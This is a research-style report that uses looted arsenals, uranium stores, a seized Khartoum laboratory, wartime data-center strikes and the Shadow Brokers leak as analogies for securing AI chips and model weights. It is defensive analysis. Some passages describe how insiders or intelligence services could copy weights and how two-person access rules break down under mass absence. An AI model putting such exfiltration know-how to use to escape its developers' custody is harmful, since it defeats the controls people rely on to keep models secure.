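Sudan's health officials had almost no warning before fighters expelled the technicians from the national public health laboratory in 2023. Fighting between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), broke out in Khartoum on April 15, and the technicians had already been forced out when the laboratory's head phoned the World Health Organization (WHO) nine days later.

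### How far the weapons spread

Nobody knows how many weapons Albanians took. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2001) describes the looting of over a thousand depots and cites estimates of half a million small arms and more than a thousand tons of ammunition. The same military news site had put the figure at 600,000 weapons the year before. It adds that the communist government probably never kept records. If so, it is hard to explain how Taylor, who writes for the Albanian outlet Exit, could give totals as exact as 549,775 firearms, 839.3 million rounds of ammunition and 16 million explosives.

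Estimates of how much the authorities recovered differ more. StrategyPage wrote in 2000 that they had recovered about 20 percent of the weapons, while Taylor, writing years later, says that amnesties had brought in 40 percent of everything taken. If her percentage holds for firearms alone, about 330,000 guns were still missing, compared with 480,000 based on the older figures. *Firearms Confiscated in Albania (2012-2016)*, a 2019 study by the regional arms-control clearinghouse SEESAC, reports that Albanian authorities could not estimate how many illicit guns civilians held. It also reports that nobody voluntarily surrendered a firearm between 2012 and 2016, and that an amnesty in early 2017 had brought in only 1,863 weapons by March.

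The guns went into use almost at once. For a while in 1997, a Kalashnikov rifle cost about $20, and in 2001 StrategyPage estimated that ethnic Albanian fighters in Macedonia could replace any weapons they handed to NATO within days. Criminals kept the guns for much longer. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* repeats a common belief that weapons from the old arsenals account for the vast majority of organized-crime killings in Albania since 1997, but there are no official statistics to check this against.

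Iraq's arsenal was much larger and emptied about as fast. The Small Arms Survey (2004) calls the collapse almost certainly one of the largest and fastest transfers of small arms ever. An American assessment made between April and June 2003 found that looters had stripped most garrisons of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, and had concentrated on the storage areas. It concluded that organized groups did much of the looting, probably with Iraqi soldiers helping or leading them. A second review, early in 2004, rated most of the 401 military sites it covered as having low vulnerability because they were abandoned or had nothing left to steal.

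By late 2006, American forces and their contractors had accounted for more than 417,000 tons of Iraqi munitions. The GAO could narrow the remainder only to between thousands and millions of tons, because prewar estimates of the stock differed by a factor of five. Insurgents made roadside bombs from looted shells, and in 2005 such bombs caused about half of American combat casualties. Looting continued after the occupiers had had time to organize. Insurgents, residents and local officials looted one depot for six months while local contractors were supposed to be clearing it.

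Libyan weapons crossed borders within months. NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, quotes a Tuareg spokesman from Mali who partly attributed his people's 2012 rebellion to the return of "our brothers" from Libya with weapons. By 2014, UN experts had traced illicit Libyan arms to at least 14 countries, according to Reuters' *Libya key source for illicit arms fuelling conflicts* (2014). Most went to Syria, Egypt and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A year later, the UN panel concluded that these arms had significantly strengthened terrorist groups in Algeria, Egypt, Mali and Tunisia.

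The flow seems to have slowed. The panel's report of June 2017 (United Nations, 2017), quoted in Zaptia (2017), *UN reports numerous Libya arms embargo violations on both conflicting sides*, found that outflows were moderate and consisted mainly of small arms. That could be an underestimate, because the panel documented seizures in Niger and Tunisia but complained that it lacked access to seizures elsewhere. According to BusinessDay, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has since said that looted Libyan weapons resurfaced in Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria.

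Governments worried most about Libya's portable anti-aircraft missiles, which one person can fire from the shoulder at an airliner. American specialists worked with Libyans from 2011 to find and destroy them. Reuters nevertheless included the missiles in its account of the trafficked weapons, and the panel's report, United Nations (2014), contains an annex on their spread. The number that left the country is uncertain.

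A missile of this kind comes in a launch tube and is harder to use than a rifle because it also needs a short-lived battery and a gripstock, the reusable handle with the trigger and electronics. *Arms diversion in Libya*, by the weapons research firm ARES, mentions a gripstock for sale online, but that is only part of the weapon. Pistols sold readily, and UN investigators found some on Facebook for more than $5,000 each, over 12 times what Libya had paid for them.

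### The missing explosives of Al Qa'qaa

In October 2004, Iraq's science ministry told the IAEA that about 342 tonnes of high explosive (195 of HMX, 141 of RDX and 6 of PETN) had disappeared from Al Qa'qaa, a munitions complex south of Baghdad. The ministry blamed looting after April 9, 2003, the day Baghdad fell. Annan (2004) passed the claim to the Security Council in *Letter dated 25 October 2004 from the Secretary-General*. The IAEA had sealed the HMX bunkers because bomb designers can mold HMX into the part that triggers a nuclear weapon.

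The news broke eight days before the American presidential election. John Kerry, the challenger, cited it as evidence that President George W. Bush had bungled the occupation. The White House replied that Saddam Hussein's forces might have removed the explosives (Broad and Sanger, 2004, *Facts and Questions About Lost Munitions*). Two separate disputes followed, over how much was missing and when it had disappeared.

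The argument about quantity was largely a misunderstanding. ABC News' *Discrepancy Found in Explosives Amounts* reported that IAEA inspectors had recorded only about three tonnes of RDX at the site in January 2003, and suggested that the other 138 might have left long before the war. Albright and Hinderstein (2004), two analysts at a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programs, accounted for all but three tonnes of this gap. Of the missing RDX, 125 tonnes were at Muaskar al Mahawil, a site about 30 miles away that Al Qa'qaa administered, and Iraq had declared that it used 10 tonnes before the war. By this count, the two sites together held about 328 tonnes of high explosive when the war began.

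The timing was harder to settle. The seals on the HMX bunkers were still intact in early March 2003. The Pentagon released a satellite photograph of trucks outside a bunker before American troops arrived, but Albright and Hinderstein point out that this bunker contained rockets. On April 18, nine days after Baghdad fell, a Minnesota television crew filmed American soldiers cutting through chains and wire seals at Al Qa'qaa and finding explosives inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Tries to Account for Missing Explosives*. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, watched the film on CNN and identified the powder as HMX or RDX, according to a transcript reproduced in Informed Comment (2004).

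The film makes it very unlikely that Iraqi forces had removed all the HMX before the invasion, though it proves this only for one bunker. American soldiers may have destroyed some of the rest. The Pentagon presented an officer who had removed explosives from the site, but its spokesman could not say for certain that they were part of the missing stock. Satellite images from November 2003 show at least four of the nine sealed bunkers still standing, so looters could have emptied those at any time that year.

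Looters would have needed organization to take most of the HMX, since moving 195 tonnes takes about 20 trips with a ten-tonne truck. No one has established who ended up with it, and the roadside bombs that followed could have been made from ordinary artillery shells, which were plentiful.

### Barrels and uranium at Tuwaitha

Tuwaitha held 500 tonnes of natural uranium and 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA (2003). The IAEA had left both in Iraq under seal since 1991 because neither could be used directly in a nuclear weapon. A state with an enrichment plant could have made bomb material from them, but a gang could not.

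People from nearby villages broke in during the weeks without guards, poured out the uranium, took the barrels and later stored drinking water in them. The American military then ordered the villagers to sell the barrels back at $3 each. Most of the uranium was still on the floor when IAEA inspectors arrived in June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement* (2003) estimated that looters had emptied about 200 containers and that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds could have been dispersed, mostly as dust that clung to the containers. That is about 1/50,000 of the stock, and the agency did not consider the material sensitive for weapons.

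The villagers were in the most danger. Greenpeace, which was campaigning for a cleanup, sent a team in June 2003 to replace contaminated barrels with clean ones. It says the team measured radiation in one home at 10,000 times the normal background.

Looters elsewhere in Iraq treated dangerous material in much the same way. In September 2003 they tore down three metal pillars at a radiation test site guarded by American soldiers and carried off powerful cobalt sources from two of the pillars. Searchers recovered both sources within days. An official told the GAO that the thieves probably wanted the metal, and that the sources may have been caught in the pulleys. About 450 of the 1,400 loose sources that American teams collected came from lightning rods, whose poles and copper wire looters apparently valued more than the radioactive tips. However, a neighboring country twice caught trucks leaving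 Iraq with unsecured radioactive sources. The drivers may have been hauling scrap, or someone may have hoped to sell the sources.

### The laboratory in Khartoum

The technicians expelled from Sudan's national public health laboratory left behind samples of measles, cholera, drug-resistant tuberculosis and a form of poliovirus. On April 25, 2023, the WHO's representative in Sudan, Nima Saeed Abid, said that one of the warring parties was using the building as a military base and called the situation "extremely, extremely dangerous", according to Medical Xpress' *'Huge biological risk' after Sudan fighters occupy lab* (2023). He did not name the party, but *Fighting Disrupts Critical Laboratory in Khartoum* reports that a medical source told CNN it was the RSF.

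WHO softened its tone over the following week. On April 27, WHO (2023) explained that it feared untrained people would accidentally infect themselves and then others. It added that violence, closed hospitals, dirty water and hunger were greater risks to health in Sudan. On May 2, a spokesman described the risk as moderate because the laboratory, without fuel or trained staff, could no longer analyze samples, according to Polity's *WHO says risk moderate after laboratory in Sudan seized by fighters* (2023). His explanation concerned lost diagnostic work, so it does not show that anyone had checked on the samples.

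Around the middle of 2023, reports still described the laboratory building as occupied, according to the *Public health round-up* (2023) in the WHO's journal. In August, the WHO delivered equipment so that a laboratory in Port Sudan could take over as the national laboratory (WHO, 2023). The army regained control of Khartoum in March 2025. At the end of that year, an association of Sudanese doctors listed the old laboratory among the heavily damaged health facilities, according to The North Africa Post and the Sudan Tribune.

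The fate of the samples is still unclear. Power cuts probably spoiled much of the frozen material, though some bacteria can survive thawing. No public evidence suggests that the fighters wanted the samples. It seems more likely that they wanted the building, since an occupier who meant to use the pathogens would have had good reason to keep the technicians.

A center in Khartoum that studied mycetoma, a disfiguring tropical disease, also lost micro-organisms gathered over 40 years, its laboratory equipment, three ultrasound machines and a stock of free medicines. Its director, identified as Fahal in a Guardian Weekly article carried by Magzter, does not say which items the fighters stole and which they destroyed. In the Sudan Tribune's *RSF destroyed $1 mln water lab in Khartoum, official says* (2025), the head of Khartoum's water authority accused the RSF of wrecking a water-testing laboratory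 worth about $1 million. He worked for the side that had just retaken the city, so he had a reason to blame the RSF.

### What looters took and what they left

Across the four countries, goods that worked as soon as somebody picked them up spread fastest and did the most harm.

| Goods | What a taker still needed | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles in Albania, Iraq and Libya | Ammunition, often from the same depot | Civilians, gangs and rebels took them within weeks or months |
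| Artillery shells in Iraq | A detonator and some skill | Insurgents turned them into roadside bombs |
| High explosive at Al Qa'qaa | A detonator and some skill | It disappeared, and any users are unknown |
| Uranium compounds at Tuwaitha | An enrichment plant | Looters poured them out and kept the barrels |
| Equipment at Iraqi nuclear sites | A factory | Somebody dismantled and removed it |
| Disease samples in Khartoum | Power, a laboratory and trained staff | Fighters took the building, and the samples' fate is unclear |

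In October 2004 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported "widespread and apparently systematic dismantlement" at sites once connected with Iraq's nuclear program, according to UN News' *UN watchdog concerned by disappearance of nuclear material from Iraq* (2004). The factory equipment taken from these sites would have been no use in a villager's home. Some of it may have gone for scrap, since Iraqi looters took pipes, wiring, windows and even whole buildings. But systematic dismantling suggests crews with tools and trucks, and probably a buyer. Over the same period, according to Arms Control Today, nobody found any weapons-sensitive nuclear material missing from Tuwaitha.

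The uranium missing from Sukhumi may be another exception, since no one nearby could have made it into a bomb. Whoever removed it presumably knew it was valuable.

These cases suggest that looters take what they can use themselves or know how to sell. Copper wire is of little direct use to a thief, but any scrap dealer will buy it. The uranium compounds at Tuwaitha had no such market, and the villagers who poured them out may not have known what they were. The rule also explains why insiders matter, since a soldier or technician knows which bunker or freezer holds something valuable and may know who would buy it. Taylor reports that weapons were stolen from an Albanian military base much later, when the state was functioning, and that many people believed it was an inside job.

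Equipment can also survive. In early 2023 the UN Development Programme bought 15 machines for diagnosing tuberculosis in Sudanese hospitals, but the war stopped the project. UNDP's *Rebuilding a critical TB diagnostic network* (2026) says that recovering machines of this kind has made faster diagnosis possible again. Looters may have had no use for them or may never have reached them.

### What this suggests for servers and accelerators

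None of these cases involved an AI data center, so any lessons for AI equipment are analogies, and they differ for the building, the chips and the model weights. The next section covers fighting around Sudan's telecom data centers.

Looters would probably first take a data center's copper cable, batteries, pipes, generators and diesel, which people can use or sell in a poor and disordered city. If they took only the cables and pumps, most of the expensive machines would remain, but nobody could run a large model there. Soldiers might also want the site as a base, as they did in Khartoum. Its strong walls and backup power would be useful to them even if they had no interest in the servers.

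Accelerators are a more tempting target than uranium compounds. A single chip for running large models can cost tens of thousands of dollars, a person can carry several, and there is a legitimate trade in used computer parts. But the most powerful chips are built into special boards and racks that need matching power and cooling, so a thief could not just plug one in. The equipment at Iraq's nuclear sites is therefore a closer parallel than the rifles. An organized crew with time, trucks and a buyer with a working facility would be the most likely to steal chips in quantity, and that buyer would more likely be a company or a state than a militia.

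Ordinary looters would value a disk of model weights for the disk itself, as looters at Tuwaitha valued the barrels. They might wipe it before selling it, or pass it on without knowing what it held, just as scrap thieves in Iraq took cobalt they may not have wanted. An informed buyer could later recover the weights from an unwiped disk, unless it was encrypted and the key was elsewhere.

Unlike ordinary looters, a foreign intelligence service or a group of former administrators who knew what the file was would not need to strip the building. Tuwaitha went unguarded for two weeks, but with the right passwords and a working machine, they could copy the weights within a day. Buying the loot back, as the American army did with the barrels, would not undo the copying.

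The analogy is weakest regarding demand. The villagers around Tuwaitha had no reason to think that anyone would pay for uranium compounds, whereas the price of AI chips is public and many people know that the models are valuable. The Iraqi and Sudanese cases are therefore fairly good evidence about opportunistic looters, but much poorer evidence about thieves who already have a buyer.

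## Data centers and their staff in recent wars and during COVID-19

Between 2021 and 2026, wars affected several computing systems that banks, telephone companies and governments depended on. Iranian drones disabled Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf. Ukraine copied its state records abroad as Russian troops advanced. Armed groups captured telecom data centers in Sudan and biometric equipment in Afghanistan. These systems resemble an AI data center more closely than an arsenal or a uranium store does, but nobody has reported that any of them lost frontier weights. The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether the people who guard and run critical sites would keep coming to work when the buildings themselves were undamaged.

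### Destroyed: the Amazon sites in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, debris from another strike damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, that morning. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks that had killed its supreme leader. The strikes were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

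AWS reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Fire crews also shut off the power and the generators while they worked, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem among the businesses affected.

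AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers with their own power and cooling. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan 2026) explains that the zones are kept apart but within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can take over another's work. AWS had planned for the loss of a building, but the drones disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, which it had not planned for.

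A second zone in AWS's Bahrain region failed in April, which took the whole region offline. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several months and had stopped billing customers, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). heise online's *After drone attack* reports that some customers' systems in the UAE were still running normally around that time.

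On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved or could use backups, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

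Neither AWS's public statements nor the press coverage of the strikes mentions intruders, stolen equipment or loss of control over the buildings. Both countries still had police, fire crews and a functioning government. The strikes therefore tested the buildings but did not show what happens when nobody guards the wreckage. Chan points out that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at these sites are meant to stop intruders and offer no defense against missiles.

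Some drives may have survived even though the data was "beyond recovery". AWS said that it could not restore access to the data, but it has not publicly explained what happened to the drives. Specialists can sometimes read a damaged drive if its data is not encrypted. In the UAE, AWS could guard a ruined data center and shred any drives left there, but in a collapsing state a salvage crew might reach them first.

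Kahn reports that Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Financial Times that an attack can also take a data center fully offline by knocking out some of its cooling units. This could be worse for custody than a direct hit on the server halls, because the storage would survive but the owner would have little reason to keep staff at the site.

### Why Iran attacked, and what it has threatened since

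Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was an attempt to find out what role data centers play in enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn reports that the US military runs some workloads on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. Nobody has shown that the damaged buildings hosted those tasks or held Claude's weights. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that sensitive government workloads stay in US facilities, though he said some contractor data might have been affected.

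RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular sites. The think tank suggests three other motives: to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to send a message to companies that support the American military, and to disrupt daily life. None of these requires taking anything from the building, so an attacker with such aims destroys copies of weights rather than spreading them.

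The Revolutionary Guard made further threats on March 31, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). It named 18 companies as targets, told their employees to leave their workplaces at once, and urged everyone living within a kilometer to evacuate. The companies included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. The list published by bne IntelliNews did not include Amazon, but a strike reportedly damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day or soon after. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only a fire at an unnamed company's facility.

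In July, the Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The claim is unconfirmed, and accounts of AWS's September announcement trace the loss of its Bahrain cloud region to March and April. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran.

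A warning to staff may matter more for custody of the machines than a missile strike, because technicians and guards who obeyed it would leave intact machines behind. That kind of abandonment emptied Tuwaitha in Iraq. It is unclear how many employees of the named companies stayed away in April. Amazon said it was putting the safety of its staff first, but did not say whether the March strikes had injured anyone (AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026)).

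Despite the attacks, work on more than $100 billion of AI building projects in the Gulf had generally continued by late October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a campus that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, were due before the end of the year. The UAE is considering spreading the later phases across the country instead of building them all on one 26-square-kilometer site. That would make it harder to disable the whole service, but it could leave more copies of the weights to guard in a collapse. The government has also looked at underground and blast-resistant buildings, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

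In the same war, a missile hit a Bank Sepah building in Tehran around March 11 while the bank was processing military salaries, according to Iran International, a Saudi-affiliated outlet cited in American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*. Iran International described the building as the bank's digital security center, but Reuters called it only an administrative building (ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026)). State television said that several employees had died. Online banking at Sepah and another large bank, Melli, was down for at least two days.

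During the war of June 2025, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow claimed an attack on the same bank. An expert later said that a wartime cyberattack had wiped data from two major Iranian banks (Iran International, *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says*). A long outage could leave soldiers and guards unpaid, but no reports link these incidents to desertions.

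### Evacuated: Ukraine's state data

Ukraine began moving its most important data abroad before Russia could destroy it. Ukrainian law had required the government to keep certain data on servers inside the country. Parliament lifted this restriction a week before the invasion of February 24, 2022, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) identifies Resolution No. 263 as the measure that let the government store its databases in foreign clouds.

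On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Liam Maxwell, who ran AWS's work with governments, had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador in London (Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022)). Within 48 hours AWS had Snowballs in Ukraine, which are portable storage devices it makes for moving data in bulk without a network. AWS flew three to Poland and sent them on from there, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine hails "priceless" help from Amazon Web Services*. Ukrainian officials copied data from government servers onto the devices, and AWS then loaded it into its data centers abroad. Many people feared that Kyiv would fall and the Russians would destroy the data (The Stack's *AWS saves Ukraine data*).

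The transfer grew to more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data from 27 ministries, 18 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies (Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*). These figures come from Amazon, which gained customers and publicity from the transfer. Three devices holding some terabytes each could not have carried all the data in one trip, so the rest must have gone by network or in later shipments. Hundreds of AWS employees helped in their own time, according to Futurescot's *Cloud tactics keep Ukraine online*.

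Sending a frontier model's weights over a one-gigabit line would take only hours, whereas Ukraine's 10 petabytes would take about two and a half years. A developer could therefore get its weights out of a threatened country if it had a few hours' warning, a working connection and somewhere safe to send them.

The Ukrainian operation also shows how little a thief would need. Someone carried a storage device to a server, an administrator with the right access copied the files, and a car or plane took the device across a border. A corrupt administrator could use the same equipment to steal files. The Ukrainian transfer was authorized, but in a collapse it may be unclear who has the right to authorize one.

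Ukraine mainly feared that Russia would destroy its records or tamper with them, so it hardly mattered that the originals stayed behind. *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* (2024) gives this reason for the move, noting that Russia would find it harder to interfere with servers elsewhere in Europe. An AI developer would also have to keep the weights file secret, so it would need to erase every copy at the abandoned site, or destroy the encryption keys, before its staff left.

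Kyiv did not fall, and the Ukrainian government could still pass a law, choose a partner and give orders to its administrators. The Gulf states might find it harder to move data abroad because they require sensitive data to stay inside their borders, according to *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Frederic Schneider, an analyst quoted in the article, proposes that they keep copies outside the Middle East under their own legal control.

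### Captured: Khartoum's telecom centers and Afghanistan's biometric records

In early February 2024, Sudan's three main mobile networks went down within days of one another, and NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet traffic, recorded a near-total national blackout. The digital-rights group Access Now relayed reports that the RSF, the paramilitary group that had reportedly occupied the national laboratory, had taken over the operators' data centers in Khartoum and switched off the service. The RSF reportedly wanted the companies to restore connections in Darfur, a region largely under its control that had been offline for months. It reportedly denied responsibility.

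Shutting down the network from the captured centers took little skill, and the ability to do so gave the RSF something to bargain with, because banking apps, aid agencies and families all depended on the phones. Running the network was harder and required the companies' engineers, fuel, and equipment at other sites. Within weeks, operators used equipment outside the capital to restore some service in army-held areas, which weakened the RSF's bargaining position. Where there was no network, many people paid to use satellite terminals, often ones that fighters controlled.

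A group that captured an AI data center might likewise find it easier to hold the site for ransom than to run the model. The owner could serve its customers from elsewhere, as the Sudanese operators did, but the captor would still have the disks and could threaten to sell or publish their contents. Phone companies had less reason to fear this because a phone network's value lies mostly in its connections.

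Afghanistan is a better test of captured data. In August 2021, the month the Taliban took Kabul, Klippenstein and Sirota reported in The Intercept that the Taliban had seized American handheld devices for identifying people. The devices, called HIIDE, store fingerprints, iris scans and personal details and can connect to larger databases. A former American special-operations soldier told them that the Taliban might need more tools to process the data, and that Pakistan's intelligence service could help. This was his guess, but a militia that captured AI weights could similarly get help from a friendly state to use them.

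The government's databases held much more than the handheld units. Guo and Noori, in MIT Technology Review, described a personnel and pay system with about half a million records on Afghan soldiers and police officers. Each record had at least 40 fields, including relatives and the elders who had vouched for the recruit, so anyone who could open a record could use it to find a family. It is still unclear how much of this information the Taliban could open. It is also unclear how often they used it to hunt people down, because neighbors and captured paper files could have identified many of the same people.

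Firmer evidence about the devices themselves comes from Germany, where members of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, bought six American military biometric devices, mostly on eBay. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that one of them, which cost $68, contained the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. It had last been used near Kandahar in 2012. These devices had apparently reached the market as surplus, so the purchase does not show what the Taliban could read, but equipment can evidently pass through several hands over a decade with readable secrets still on it, and the sellers may not know.

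The security of the Afghan personnel data failed because the Afghan government and its American partners had gathered the data for many people in the field who needed it every day, and so made it easy to open. Model weights could be exposed for the same reason, although using them requires accelerators, while a personnel record is useful to anyone who can read it.

### Staff and guards during COVID-19

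Absence among essential workers rose less during COVID-19 than many planners had feared. Groenewold and colleagues (2020), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared health-related absence in March and April 2020 with the previous five years and found no overall increase among full-time workers, though absence rose significantly in some occupations, such as health-care support and personal care. Absence was higher in the wave of January 2022, when about 3.6 million Americans, only a little over 2 percent of people with jobs, missed work because of their own illness, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

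Some local shortages were much worse than the national averages. In early April 2020, nearly 20 percent of New York City's uniformed police officers were out sick at the same time. The city remained under control, and the streets were unusually empty because most people were staying at home. But a data center there that relied on a quick police response would have depended on this reduced force.

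Some infrastructure operators protected small groups of irreplaceable staff by isolating them at work. In the spring of 2020, more than 30 people who run New York State's electricity grid moved into trailers at its two control centers to avoid catching COVID-19. Some power plants made similar arrangements, and some data-center operators stocked food and beds so that a shift could stay on site. Isolation works when the crew is small and willing, and when people outside can deliver food and look after the crew's families. An AI data center could probably isolate its technicians, but a guard force that patrols a large campus around the clock is bigger and harder to house.

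During COVID-19, nuclear regulators kept guards in place partly by relaxing the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let plants ask for temporary exemptions that raised the limit on working hours from 72 to 86 a week. It also let them postpone some security training and annual exercises, and suspended the mock attacks it uses to test guard forces. None of this caused a known theft, but each exemption left guards more tired or less practiced, so the risk grew the longer it lasted.

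International inspections also continued. Commercial flights had stopped, so the IAEA chartered aircraft for its inspectors for the first time, and the inspectors spent weeks in quarantine before they could enter some countries. The governments they dealt with could still let them in, unlike in Sukhumi in the 1990s.

Online crime grew during the pandemic, while physical guarding held. Complaints to the FBI's internet crime center rose 69 percent, from 467,361 in 2019 to 791,790 in 2020, though people who spent more time online may also have been readier to report. In Britain, Buil-Gil and colleagues found that reported cybercrime was especially high during the two months of strictest lockdown. The increase mainly affected individuals, and much of it was online shopping fraud and hacking of email and social media accounts. This is weak evidence about the security of model weights, because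 stealing a frontier model is very different from defrauding an online shopper. The shift to remote work is more relevant, because an administrator who manages servers from home needs a connection that an attacker can also try to use.

### What a deadlier pandemic would change

In most countries, COVID-19 killed less than 1 percent of the people it infected, and a far smaller share of those of working age. Fear of a deadlier disease could keep many more people at home than illness did during COVID-19. In 2006 the US government told organizations to plan for up to 40 percent of their staff to be absent in the worst weeks of an influenza pandemic, including people who stayed home to care for relatives or avoid infection.

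Gershon and colleagues (2010) asked 1,103 essential workers, including police officers and health workers, whether they would report for duty in a serious pandemic. About 80 percent said they would be able to, 65 percent said they would be willing to, and only 49 percent said both. Survey answers are a poor guide to behavior, and most essential workers kept working in 2020. But the survey described a more frightening disease than COVID-19 turned out to be, so its results and what happened in 2020 don't contradict each other.

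Even if most staff came in, a site could lose the few people its security depended on. Suppose four administrators can authorize access to the weights and the rules require two of them to be present. If each is independently absent 2 percent of the time, fewer than two will be available on about one day in 30,000. With 40 percent absence, that happens on 18 percent of days. With 51 percent absence, as in the survey by Gershon and colleagues, it happens on about a third of days. The real figures could be worse because coworkers infect one another.

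On those days the company would have to choose between losing access to its own systems and letting one person act alone. In 2020, regulators relaxed rules that were much less important. A single tired administrator with full access and money worries would be in much the same position as the lone employees who stole uranium in Russia in the early 1990s.

High absence would also leave the police, utilities and banks that a site relies on short of staff at the same time. During COVID-19, an organization with a local staff shortage could usually get help from elsewhere. A company with sites in several countries could still lock its accounts or move its work abroad, but only while it still had a network connection and enough of its own staff.

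Even so, state control can survive mass death. In 1918 influenza killed about a fifth of the population of Western Samoa, one of the highest death rates recorded in that pandemic. New Zealand, which had occupied the islands in 1914, went on governing them, although its handling of the outbreak caused lasting resentment. But the administration had the backing of New Zealand, which the disease had hit much less severely, and a large country in a global pandemic might have no such outside support.

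## How leaked software and weights differ from stolen material

Secret files can leak from a country whose government is working normally. In 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence service, and other countries' hackers used them in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. AI models leaked from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. These leaks show what can happen after a file is stolen, which the Soviet thefts can't show because uranium can't be copied.

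### The Shadow Brokers

The group, which called itself the Shadow Brokers, appeared in August 2016 and tried to auction a collection of tools, but few people bid (mnemonic, 2017). On April 14, 2017, it gave away a set of tools for breaking into Windows computers. *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported that day that security experts considered it the group's most damaging release so far, and that many people believed the group had ties to the Russian government. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they got the files. In August 2016, the FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, for hoarding secret documents at home, but prosecutors never accused him of passing them to anyone.

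One of the tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the Windows file-sharing system to run programs on another computer without a password. Attackers could then install a second tool, DoublePulsar, as a hidden back door. Microsoft had fixed most of the flaws a month before the release, so *Microsoft's Quiet Patching of Shadow Brokers' NSA Hacks Signals Policy Win* (Hackett, 2017), published the day after the release, described it as the "Microsoft apocalypse" that wasn't. But a fix protects only the computers whose owners install it. By April 25, more than 200,000 machines reportedly had DoublePulsar installed.

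On May 12 a program called WannaCry began copying itself between computers using EternalBlue. It encrypted each victim's files and demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017), and infected more than 300,000 computers. A British researcher registered a web address that made the program stop spreading, which might have prevented many more infections. Estimates of the losses run as high as $4 billion. In December 2017 the American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

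NotPetya followed on June 27. It looked like another extortion program, but victims could not get their files back even if they paid. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Inside a company's network, it spread using passwords collected from infected machines and EternalBlue, another of the leaked tools. In February 2018 Britain and the United States attributed it to the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. The White House put the damage in the billions of dollars, and Tom Bossert, its former homeland security adviser, later put the total at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), though the security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian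 military intelligence officers, whose malware had cost just three victims nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

The leak accounts for only part of this damage. NotPetya could use stolen passwords to spread to computers that had Microsoft's fix, so it would have done harm even without the leaked tool, EternalBlue. WannaCry depended on EternalBlue much more.

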